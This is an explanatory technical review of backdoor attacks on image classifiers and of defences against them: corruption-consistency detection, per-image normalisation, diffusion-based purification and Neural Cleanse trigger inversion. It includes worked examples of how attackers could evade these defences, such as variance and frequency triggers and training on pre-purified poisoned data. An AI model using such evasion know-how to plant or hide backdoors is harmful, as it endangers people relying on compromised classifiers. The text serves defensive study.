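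*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which damages an image in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, TeCo records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does. It then calculates the standard deviation of the 15 numbers. With only three kinds of damage, a clean image might give 3, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of about 0.5. A triggered image might give 1, 6 and 6, a standard deviation of about 2.4, because one kind of damage destroys the trigger and the others barely affect it.

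TeCo needs neither clean images nor the classifier's output probabilities, and its AUROC averaged 94.3% over seven attacks, five datasets and several networks. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a working detector needs one, and with the same cut-off for every attack, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly. It may also need 75 extra predictions for each image. An attacker who trained against TeCo lowered its AUROC on one attack from 86.8% to 59.1% on CIFAR-10, but the same approach failed on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where TeCo still scored about 91%.

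### How the detectors would handle high contrast

None of these three studies tested a natural-statistic trigger, but simple calculations show what to expect. Suppose the backdoor activates when the grey-level variance reaches 1,000.

STRIP changes the contrast whenever it mixes two images. If they are unrelated and contribute equally, the variance of the mixture is a quarter of the sum of their variances. A triggered image with a variance of 1,200 and a clean one with 400 give (1,200 + 400)/4 = 400, so the mixture has too little contrast to carry the trigger. The predictions then vary as they would for a clean image, so STRIP lets the triggered image through. Adding the pixel values at full strength would give 1,600 and keep the trigger. But two clean images with variances of 600 would then give 1,200, so clean images would look suspicious too, and STRIP still couldn't clearly tell them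 from triggered ones.

SCALE-UP's result depends on how dark the image is. A four-pixel image with grey values of 70, 70, 130 and 130 has a variance of 1,200. Multiplying the values by 3 gives 210, 210, 255 and 255, because values are capped at 255, and the variance drops to 675. Multiplying by 5 or more turns the whole image white. An image with values of 10, 10, 70 and 70 also starts with a variance of 1,200, but its variance stays above 7,000 at all five multipliers. SCALE-UP would probably flag the second image and pass the first, though both carry the same trigger.

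TeCo has the best chance of the three. Damage that washes out an image, such as fog, should disable a contrast trigger at low severity, while damage that preserves contrast should not. If the 15 kinds include both, the severity at which the trigger fails will vary widely between them, which is the sign used in TeCo to detect triggers. An experiment would be needed to show whether the severities vary more than they do for clean images.

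### INK's results under five transformations

Liu and colleagues tested their variance trigger, INK, against transformations of the input. They compared INK-I, which changes labels, and INK-L, the clean-label version, with WaNet, LIRA and two clean-label attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. The transformations were random noise, optical distortion (which bends the image as a poor lens would), random affine changes (such as shifting, turning and slanting), shrinking with padding, and a median filter with downscaling. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes fine detail. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

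| Dataset and transformation | WaNet | LIRA | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus | INK-I | INK-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 98.6 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Noise | 58.9 | 13.5 | 52.3 | 93.8 | 99.3 | 96.7 |
| Optical distortion | 62.4 | 98.7 | 46.9 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 95.4 |
| Affine change | 39.5 | 96.1 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Shrink and pad | 51.9 | 96.1 | 45.2 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
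| Median filter, downscaling | 39.9 | 98.4 | 37.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 93.7 |
| GTSRB, none | 95.9 | 98.7 | 90.3 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| Noise | 3.0 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| Optical distortion | 61.6 | 99.3 | 67.6 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 75.8 |
| Affine change | 71.0 | 93.3 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 95.3 | 86.8 |
| Shrink and pad | 47.8 | 99.6 | 55.8 | 87.9 | 97.2 | 90.0 |
| Median filter, downscaling | 19.9 | 85.7 | 46.3 | 76.7 | 87.6 | 78.3 |

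On CIFAR-10, both versions of INK still gave at least 93% of triggered images the attacker's label under every transformation. The transformations weakened INK more on GTSRB, where that rate fell to 75.8% for INK-L under optical distortion and 78.3% under the median filter. For INK-I, it fell to 86.9% and 87.6% under the same two transformations.

Other attacks were also hard to disable. Across the five transformations on GTSRB, INK-I and LIRA both average about 93%, and INK-L (84%) is only slightly ahead of Narcissus (82%). Liu and colleagues explain that LIRA and Narcissus include several image transformations in their training, much as Li and colleagues' prepared attackers did. INK-I reaches its average without such training. LIRA's drop to 13.5% under noise on CIFAR-10 suggests that a prepared attack can do very badly against a transformation it hasn't trained for.

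The comparison doesn't test a simple static patch, so a reader can't tell whether these settings would have stopped BadNets. It also doesn't report clean accuracy under the transformations, so it's unclear whether a user could have used stronger settings without losing too much accuracy.

### Why the variance survives

Flipping an image doesn't change its variance, because variance doesn't depend on where each pixel is. Liu and colleagues say clipping also preserves variance, but if they mean cropping, this is true only when the remaining part has the same variance as the whole image. A crop that keeps only plain sky, for example, would have much lower variance.

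Random noise adds its own variance to the image's, so it can only raise the total, unless many pixels hit the limits of the brightness scale. The noise that reduced the BadNets model to 36.4% clean accuracy has a variance of 20² = 400 in each colour channel, or about 133 after the three channels are averaged into one grey value. It would raise a triggered image's variance from 1,200 to about 1,333, which keeps the trigger, and could also add the trigger to a clean image by raising its variance from 900 to about 1,033.

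Rotation and padding replace some pixels with black. Suppose an image has mean m and variance s², and a fraction r of its pixels become 0. If the remaining pixels are representative of the whole image, the new mean is (1 − r)m and the new average of the squared pixel values is (1 − r)(s² + m²). The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean:

(1 − r)(s² + m²) − (1 − r)²m² = (1 − r)s² + r(1 − r)m²

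The second term can't be negative, so at least a share 1 − r of the variance remains. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees inside a frame of the same size leaves a regular octagon that covers 82.8% of the frame, with black corners filling the rest, so at least about 83% of the variance remains. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image to 28 by 28 pixels leaves 77% of the frame covered, so at least about 77% of the variance remains, minus a little lost by averaging neighbouring pixels.

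The second term can be large, because black corners add contrast to a bright picture. The rotation would raise the variance of an image with a mean of 100 from 1,200 to about 2,420. For a clean image with the same mean, the variance would rise from 300 to about 1,670, well above the threshold of 1,000. The rotation would therefore leave the trigger in place and also add it to clean images.

This changes if the user adds the padding after standardising the pixels (subtracting the training set's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation). Zero then stands for average brightness instead of black, and m is close to 0 for a typical image, so only the first term remains. The variance falls from 1,200 to 994, just below the threshold. An attacker who expects this can start with a variance of 1,207 or more. Because variance grows with the square of the stretch, this takes only about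 10% more stretching than reaching the threshold exactly.

INK's own bound is much looser. Liu and colleagues define V as 100 times the variance and show that at least (1 − r)(V − 100) remains. Their clean-label experiments used a threshold of V = 160. For an image exactly at that threshold, their bound guarantees only about 50 after a 45-degree rotation, whereas the formula above guarantees about 133. Their bound is looser because the proof leaves out the contribution of the black pixels and then subtracts a further constant. To be sure of staying above 160, an attacker would need to start at about 293 by their bound, or 193 by the formula above.

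Smoothing, by contrast, reduces the variance because it makes neighbouring pixels closer in value. The size of the reduction depends on the picture. A median filter removes fine texture but leaves broad areas of light and dark, which may explain why the filter weakened INK without stopping it. The drop under optical distortion on GTSRB is harder to explain. Perhaps the distortion pushes the background out of the frame and leaves an unrepresentative part of the sign. The network's learned measure of contrast may also be less stable than the variance itself.

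### Equalising the contrast

None of the five transformations sets the contrast to a fixed level. Per-image normalisation does. It calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of each image's grey values, then replaces every pixel value p with

M + D × (p − m)/s

where M and D are the same for all images. Every image then has a mean of M and a standard deviation of D.

The triggered image has grey values of 70, 70, 130 and 130, and its clean original has 85, 85, 115 and 115. Their standard deviations (dividing by four, the number of pixels) are 30 and 15. Rescaling both to a mean of M = 100 and a standard deviation of D = 20 gives 80, 80, 120 and 120. The model receives the same input for both images, so it must give the same answer.

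The standardisation in the INK experiments doesn't do this. It uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, which divides every image's variance by the same number, so an image with unusually high contrast still stands out. A defender would also need to scale the three colour channels by the same factor, because with separate factors the variance of the grey average would still depend on how closely the channels agree.

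The defender doesn't need to know the threshold, because INK's attacker sets it near one end of the range of variances, such as the highest or lowest 5% of the training images. Setting D to give a typical variance avoids both ends. Fixing the mean brightness as well would defeat the related statistic that Liu and colleagues tried, the variance divided by the mean.

This is a derivation, and Liu and colleagues report no experiment with per-image normalisation. Li and colleagues ran a related test, but only on patch triggers, and they changed the contrast at random instead of equalising it. Normalisation might reduce clean accuracy only slightly, since contrast changes of up to 40% lowered it by no more than 0.7 points in their test. However, normalisation would change the contrast of some images by more than 40%, and a foggy scene stretched to normal contrast may look unlike the foggy images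 a model was trained on.

Real images also have more than two grey levels, so equal variance doesn't make them identical. INK's attacker subtracts the darkest value in the image from every pixel, raises the results to a power and mixes them with the original. This changes the balance of dark and light tones as well as the contrast, and normalisation doesn't restore that balance. If the network has learned to react partly to it, some of the backdoor could survive.

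An attacker can also avoid the defence by using a local statistic. Suppose the trigger is high variance in an 8 by 8 pixel corner, which is 1/16 of a CIFAR-10 image, and the whole image has a variance of 900. The attacker raises the corner's variance from 100 to 3,600 without changing its average brightness. The image's variance rises by only 3,500/16, to about 1,119. Normalising it back to 900 reduces the corner's variance by the same proportion, to about 2,900, which is still 29 times its original value.

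The same problem arises with frequencies. The variance of an image is the sum of the variances of its coarse and fine patterns, and normalisation scales them all equally. If fine detail contributes 90 of a total variance of 900 and the attacker adds another 360, its share rises to 450 of 1,260, or 36%. Normalising the total back to 900 leaves that share at 36%, or about 321. Normalisation therefore does not affect a trigger defined by the share of fine detail, and a trigger defined by its absolute strength keeps most of the increase. The defender could fix the contrast of every region and every frequency band separately, but that would alter clean images far more, and it may then be better to rebuild the whole image with a generative model.

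## Can a generative model rebuild the image without the trigger?

A generative model can often rebuild an image without a trigger such as a patch or faint overlay, because these are rare in the photographs it was trained on. High contrast is common in those photographs, so the model is unlikely to remove it when it is used as a trigger.

Early purifiers used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on clean photographs may fail to reproduce a trigger such as a yellow square, but it also tends to lose fine detail. Februus (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) limits this loss by cutting out only the suspicious region and inpainting it, that is, filling the hole with plausible content. A later method, BDMAE, does the same with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to restore hidden parts of an image.

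Cutting out part of an image only works if the trigger is confined to that part. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10. It reduced BadNets' success rate from almost 100% to 1.1%, but Blended still succeeded 99.9% of the time because its overlay covers the whole image. Their own method, ZIP, rebuilds the whole image with a diffusion model.

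### How a diffusion model removes a trigger

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the random noise that its developers have added to many photographs. To purify an image, a defender damages it with noise or blur and then runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. Where the damage has hidden a detail, the network fills it in with whatever usually appears in similar photographs.

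ZIP damages the image by blurring it:

1. Divide the image into small blocks and replace each block with its average colour. On CIFAR-10, also make a grey copy of the image.
2. Start a new picture from pure noise and let a ready-made diffusion model denoise it.
3. At each step, replace the coarse part of the new picture with the coarse part of the blurred image, so that the diffusion model supplies only the fine detail.

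Suppose a block contains two pixels, both with a value of 100. A checkerboard trigger changes them to 40 and 160. The average is still 100, so the blur removes the trigger completely. A plain bright patch changes both to 160, which raises the average to 160, so the brightness carries over into the new picture. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, the new picture is the clean image plus the blurred trigger, with some error in the fine detail. They expect the blurred trigger to be too weak or too distorted to activate the backdoor.

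ZIP works without the classifier's weights, clean images or extra predictions from the classifier. Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks were BadNets, Blended and the prepared patch attack that Li and colleagues designed to survive transformations. Average attack success fell from 89–100% to 5.9–8.9%. Average clean accuracy fell by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on GTSRB and 3.0 on Imagenette.

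Blended was the hardest of the three attacks to defend against. On CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced its success rate to 7.8%, but the model then classified only 58% of the triggered images correctly, and clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 72.6%. On Imagenette, blurring with blocks 2 pixels wide left Blended with a success rate of 26.1% and clean accuracy at 84.1%. Blocks of 4 gave 8.4% and 81.4%, and blocks of 8 gave 7.7% and 71.0%. The last increase in blur therefore lowered clean accuracy by about ten points but reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.7 points. With the grey copy alone, Blended's success rate was 99.4%.

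### How much noise is enough?

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, damage the image with noise instead of blur. Each noisy pixel is

√a × (original value) + √(1 − a) × (random noise)

where a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the number of noise steps rises. If the trigger changes the pixel values by d₁, d₂, … dₙ, the noisy triggered image differs from the noisy clean one by

D = a × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (2 × (1 − a))

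The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how easily someone could tell the noised images with and without the trigger apart. It shrinks with every step of added noise. With pixel values from −1 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.1 gives D = 0.495 when a is 0.99, but only 0.045 when a is 0.9, which means more noise. Changing the pixel by 1 still gives D = 4.5 when a is 0.9, so a strong trigger needs far more noise to hide it than a faint one.

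The noise also hides the object. The table shows the averages, in per cent, that Yang and colleagues report for attacks with faint triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Noise steps | Attack success rate | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.6 | 62.5 | 92.1 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 78.7 | 91.2 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 83.0 | 82.3 |

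With fewer than 20 steps, many triggers survive. Beyond 20, the extra noise removes no additional triggers, and clean accuracy drops quickly. The exact values are less certain than the trend, because the paper's separate results for the five faint attacks at 20 steps average 3.6% attack success instead of 1.7%.

Removing a conspicuous trigger takes about 120 steps of noise, which would ruin the rest of the image. SampDetox therefore first adds 20 steps of noise everywhere and denoises the image. It then compares the result with the original, adds stronger noise where the two differ most, and denoises again. This second stage relies on a pattern seen in ten attacks on CIFAR-10, where the triggers that survived light noise were also conspicuous. The diffusion model should rebuild the areas containing such triggers badly, so the comparison should show where they are.

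Like ZIP, SampDetox needs only the image and a diffusion model. Across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from at least 91% to between 1.5% and 11.0%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. The worst result was for SIG, an attack that covers the whole image with sine-wave stripes. The first stage alone left SIG's success rate at 92.3%, and both stages together reduced it to 11.0%. Even then, the model classified only 65% of the striped images correctly, probably because the stripes leave few clean areas to rebuild from. SIG also had the highest remaining success rate on GTSRB and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

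Purifying and classifying one image took 0.50 seconds, or 0.07 with a shortcut that skips most of the denoising steps. Classification alone took 0.04 seconds.

### Why published results disagree

Researchers who propose a new purifier usually test older ones too, and their results vary widely. With ZIP as the defence, the BadNets attack succeeded 5.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 in ZIP's own paper and 7.2% in tests by Yang and colleagues. *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports attack success rates of 100% against ZIP and 98.8% against SampDetox. Yang and colleagues had reported 2.1% against SampDetox.

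The patch may be part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues used a checkerboard, which largely averages out under a blur. In other tests, ZIP left BadNets at 5.6% with a 3 by 3 pixel patch but at 39.1% with a 7 by 7 one. *BadToken* (2025) reports that patches also often remained recognisable after ZIP in tests on an image-captioning model. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way.

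The diffusion model's training data also matters. Yang and colleagues normally used a model trained on the same dataset as the classifier. When they used one trained on ImageNet to purify CIFAR-10 images, the classifier recognised far fewer of the images that had carried visible triggers. Somebody defending an unusual classifier, such as one for X-rays, may therefore need a collection of suitable images.

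### Painting over one region at a time

In September 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, returned to the idea of removing a region. Their method, TRIM, uses the classifier's answers to find the region:

1. Divide the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, and ignore any region larger than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
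2. Paint over one of the remaining regions and ask the classifier for a new label. Restore the region and repeat with the next.
3. Mark every region whose removal changed the label.
4. Paint over all the marked regions together and classify the result.

The defender needs the classifier's labels but no weights or clean data. TRIM also stores a description of each region it has checked, so it can skip similar ones later. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about 10% of regions still needed checking.

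The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, which is another name for Imagenette. TRIM reduced the success rate of BadNets from 97.2% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.0% to 6.0% on ImageNet-10, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2% and from 85.1% to 78.7%. The success rate of Blended fell from 100% to about 6% on both datasets, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a trigger size of 3 by 3 pixels for all these tests, so their Blended trigger is presumably a small translucent patch. A faint overlay on the whole picture would not form a small region, so TRIM might never check it.

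TRIM did worst against an input-aware attack, in which a network generates a different trigger for each image. It reduced the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 16.3%. Images with two triggers can also be a problem, because if either trigger is enough to produce the target label, painting over only one does not change the prediction. TRIM reduced the success rate of a two-trigger attack to 3.5%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy warn against treating this as a guarantee.

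The method is also sensitive to its settings. In a test with a larger patch on ImageNet-10, TRIM was allowed to select a 0.35 share of regions instead of 0.15. Clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 62.0%, and attack success rose from 3.6% to 9.3%. Painting over more of the picture evidently removed parts of the object that the classifier needed.

Repainting an ImageNet-10 image with a diffusion model took about 7 seconds. A simple fill from neighbouring pixels takes about 0.02 seconds, and TRIM uses it for small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

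### Redrawing the image from a description

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) gives the diffusion model more information about what the picture should contain. A separate tagging model first produces a list of words for the original image, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a more detailed numerical description. SemPurify then blurs the image and has Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, redraw it. The blurred image guides the layout, and the words and numerical description guide the content.

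A patch may fool the backdoored classifier without fooling the tagging model. In one example, the classifier labelled a triggered church "dog", but none of the tags mentioned a dog. The defender needs no access to the classifier's weights or predictions, but must trust the tagging model.

Yu and colleagues tested five attacks: BadNets, the prepared patch attack, WaNet and two versions of Blended, one with random noise and one with a cartoon. The table gives their averages in per cent, before and after purification.

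| Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly after purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 1.2 | 89.4 → 86.3 | 85.0 |
| GTSRB | 99.8 → 2.4 | 98.1 → 90.8 | 85.8 |
| Imagenette | 89.9 → 3.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 | 82.6 |

The prepared patch attack kept the highest success rate, 7.3% on Imagenette. The cartoon overlay still succeeded 6.1% of the time on the same dataset. Clean accuracy fell most with WaNet, from 98.1% to 81.6% on GTSRB.

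The numerical description prevents the diffusion model from inventing too much. When SemPurify ran without it on Imagenette, the success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 1.0% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy also fell from 83.2% to 68.8%. As with noise, preserving less of the original picture makes the result safer but reduces clean accuracy.

SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per Imagenette image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 1.04 for ZIP and 12.2 for SampDetox. Yang and colleagues had found SampDetox much faster than ZIP when neither used the shortcut. Yu and colleagues may have used the shortcut only for ZIP, which could explain the reversal.

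The next table gives each paper's own CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for the four diffusion and repainting methods. The classifiers and patches differ, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but the table shows how far each method's worst result is from its result on the standard patch.

| Method | BadNets, attack success | BadNets, clean accuracy | Worst attack, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
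| ZIP | 100.0 → 5.5 | 82.3 → 79.0 | Blended, 100.0 → 7.8 |
| SampDetox | 100.0 → 2.1 | 92.0 → 89.6 | SIG, 98.5 → 11.0 |
| TRIM | 97.2 → 3.3 | 91.3 → 87.2 | Input-aware, 98.1 → 16.3 |
| SemPurify | 100.0 → 0.9 | 88.4 → 86.7 | Cartoon overlay, 99.6 → 2.4 |

### Attackers who know about the purifier

An attacker can run poisoned images through the purifier before training on them, so that the classifier learns whatever is left of the trigger. Shi and colleagues consider such an attacker for ZIP. The threat is serious because, as their proof shows, the blurred trigger stays in the purified image, and a classifier can learn to react to a blurred patch if it sees enough of them. Yang and colleagues also evaluated SampDetox against adaptive attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no attack designed to defeat TRIM, and the main SemPurify experiments don't include one designed to defeat SemPurify,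 so the low attack success rates reported for both defences apply only to attackers who didn't expect them.

### High contrast already looks natural

The argument for purification depends on the trigger being unusual. Shi and colleagues say that engineered triggers are unlikely to appear in a diffusion model's training data, and Yang and colleagues assume in their proof that this data contains no information about the trigger. Neither condition holds for INK, whose trigger is a grey-level variance above a threshold. A diffusion model's training data will include many sunlit, high-contrast photographs, so an image whose contrast has been stretched to exceed the threshold may resemble them.

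The INK experiments did not include a purifier, so what follows is inference from how each method works.

ZIP preserves much of the variance directly. The variance of an image is the variance of its block averages plus the average variance inside the blocks. ZIP keeps the block averages and invents the rest, and the invented detail can only add to the total. Suppose each block has 2 by 2 pixels, with a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent pixels and 0.85 between diagonal ones. The block averages then keep

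(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.91

of the variance. An image with a variance of 1,200 keeps at least about 1,095, which is still above a threshold of 1,000. This minimum is approximate, because ZIP relies more on the diffusion model's own guess in the last steps. Larger blocks would lower it, but the diffusion model would probably add high-contrast detail to a high-contrast scene.

For SampDetox, the formula for D can be used to compare a contrast change with a patch. Suppose every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is 15 grey levels from the average. Doubling the contrast moves each of the 1,024 pixels by 15 levels, so the squared changes add up to 1,024 × 225 = 230,400. For a 3 by 3 patch that changes each of its pixels by 128 levels, the sum is 9 × 16,384 = 147,456. The contrast change is therefore easier to detect than the patch at every noise level, even though each pixel changes only slightly.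 The second stage is unlikely to help, because it looks for areas that the diffusion model rebuilt badly, and a natural-looking image may have none.

TRIM would sometimes disable a variance-based trigger by accident. Suppose an image has a variance of 1,200, and a bright patch of sky covers 5% of it and lies 70 grey levels above the average. Painting over the patch at average brightness would lower the variance to about 940, which disables the trigger and changes the label. But if the attacker had stretched the image to a variance of 1,500, about 1,240 would remain and the trigger would still work. TRIM seems better suited to natural triggers that are small objects, such as a pair of jeans that takes up little of the image. On ImageNet-10, it reduced the success rate of VSSC, an attack with visible, meaningful triggers, from 91.6% to 5.1%.

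SemPurify uses a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the broad areas of light and dark. Its tags may preserve the lighting too. The tags for the church photograph included "cloudy" and "stormy", and a text-to-image model could easily recreate the original contrast from such words.

The closest experiments involve other triggers that cover the whole image, and they don't all support this reasoning. The Low Frequency attack adds a smooth pattern that should survive blurring, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, ZIP reduced its success rate from 99.5% to 5.9% and SampDetox reduced it to 3.0%. It seems that part of a trigger can survive without activating the backdoor. However, that attack relies on a particular faint pattern, which small errors in the rebuilt image could spoil. A variance trigger only needs the overall spread of pixel values to stay high. SampDetox also reduced the success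 rate of BPP, which rounds colours to fewer levels, to 6.2%. A little noise can hide the marks that rounding leaves in the fine differences between neighbouring colours.

A defender could begin to test the inference without a backdoored model by purifying a few hundred clean, high-contrast photographs and measuring their variance before and after. If most stay above a plausible threshold, the purifier offers little protection against INK. If many fall below it, the defender could then purify triggered images and check whether a model backdoored with INK still gives them the target label.

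## How does a defender search a model for a small trigger?

For each class, a defender can search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class, and suspect a class whose pattern is unusually small. This works well for triggers the size of a sticker. It has little chance of finding a trigger that consists of high contrast across the whole image, because a small pattern barely changes the image's overall contrast.

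Wang, Yao and colleagues set out the method, called trigger inversion, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and many later search methods build on it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which teams competed to detect backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach.

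### Finding the smallest pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern and a mask. The pattern gives a colour for every pixel position, and the mask gives a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there. Each new pixel value is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

where x is the original value, Δ is the pattern's value and m is the mask's value at that position. This is the Blended attack's formula with a separate weight for each position.

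For a candidate target label t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives t a high probability. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so an opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels has a size of 9. The number λ sets how much the search penalises size.

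Suppose λ is 0.01. A mask of size 9 that gives the target label a probability of 0.95 scores 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. A mask of size 100 that raises the probability to 0.99 scores 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01, so the search selects the small mask even though it gives the target label a slightly lower probability.

The defender uses the weights to calculate how each mask and pattern value affects the score, changes all the values slightly to lower the score, and repeats. *Neural Cleanse* adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to the target label. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes the usual schedule, in which λ starts low so that the search can find a pattern that works, then rises gradually to shrink the pattern.

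If an attacker has trained the model to react to a 4 by 4 patch on any image, a mask covering 16 pixels is enough to make the model predict the target label. For a class without a backdoor, the pattern has to outweigh all the evidence that an image belongs to another class, which usually takes many more pixels.

### The outlier test

After repeating the search for every class, the defender has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is suspicious. For example, the sizes for a ten-class model might be 95, 100, 105, 98, 110, 102, 90, 107, 99 and 20.

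1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Calculate each size's distance from the median. The distances are 4.5, 0.5, 5.5, 1.5, 10.5, 2.5, 9.5, 7.5, 0.5 and 79.5.
3. Find the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation. It is 5.
4. Divide each distance by 1.4826 times this number. The result is the anomaly index.

The constant 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.7. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the defender would flag this one. No other class in the example has an index above 1.5.

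Medians make the test more sensitive here. If the test used the mean and standard deviation instead, the last class would lie only about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, because its own small mask increases the standard deviation.

The index also depends on how much the mask sizes of the other classes vary. If those sizes were 40, 60, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130, 150 and 170, the median absolute deviation would be 35, and a mask of size 20 would have an index of 1.4. In the original example, the test would flag any last mask smaller than about 85. The test may therefore flag a class whose pattern is only slightly smaller than usual, or miss one whose pattern is very small.

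### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) or faces (YouTube Face and PubFig), and had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two recognised faces and had backdoors from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons. One trigger was a square and the other a watermark, and each covered about 7% of the image.

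All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The test also identified the correct target label each time. On the traffic-sign model, the recovered mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and appeared in the same place. On the Trojan Square model, the search found a smaller pattern that exploited the same backdoor. Its mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and looked quite different.

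Searching every class can be slow. The YouTube Face model has 1,283 classes, and at 14.6 seconds each the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. A faster version searched each class briefly, then ran the full search on only the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. It took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

### Repairing the model

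Once defenders have recovered a trigger, they can repair the model by pruning the neurons that respond to it. They compare each neuron's activity on clean images with its activity on the same images carrying the recovered trigger, then set the outputs of the most affected neurons to zero. On the traffic-sign model, pruning about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The most affected 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but pruning only those did not stop it, because other neurons could also activate it.

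Pruning depends on the recovered trigger activating the same neurons as the attacker's trigger. On the Trojan Square model, disabling 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

Retraining on triggered images with correct labels worked better. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images and pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of them, keeping the true labels. For PubFig, which is small, they used all the training images. They then trained the model on the set once, and it learned to ignore the trigger. The table compares this with retraining on clean images alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate with the attacker's own trigger, in per cent.

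| Model | Before repair | Retrained with recovered trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.4 / 93.4 |
| GTSRB | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 92.0 / 95.7 |
| YouTube Face | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.8 / 95.1 |
| PubFig | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.5 / 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.4 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 0.0 |

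For the four BadNets models, nearly all the benefit of retraining came from using the recovered trigger. Clean images never contain the white square, so retraining on them alone does little to change how the model responds to it. The Trojan Attack had altered a few neurons, and ordinary retraining easily disturbed those changes.

These results date from 2019 and cover conspicuous patches. After several years of competitions, Reese and colleagues still describe the complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved, because a repaired model may keep traces that the defender can't detect.

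### Triggers that the search misses

Large triggers make the target label harder to tell apart from the other classes. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the 32 by 32 traffic-sign images from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14, or 196 pixels, the mask for the target label was no longer unusually small and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They explain that models with more classes usually need larger patterns to push images into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

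A trigger can also be large without being conspicuous. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that changes every pixel slightly, using the same pattern on every image. The attack's anomaly index was only 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The paper attributes these low values to the size penalty, which favours small patches over faint patterns that cover the whole image.

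Under the mask formula, such a pattern has a large total mask value. Brightening a pixel from 100 to 108 with a white pattern takes a mask value of 8/155, or about 0.05. Darkening it to 92 with a black pattern takes 0.08. If the pattern brightens half of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and darkens the other half by these amounts, the mask values add up to about 67, more than seven times the total for an opaque 3 by 3 patch.

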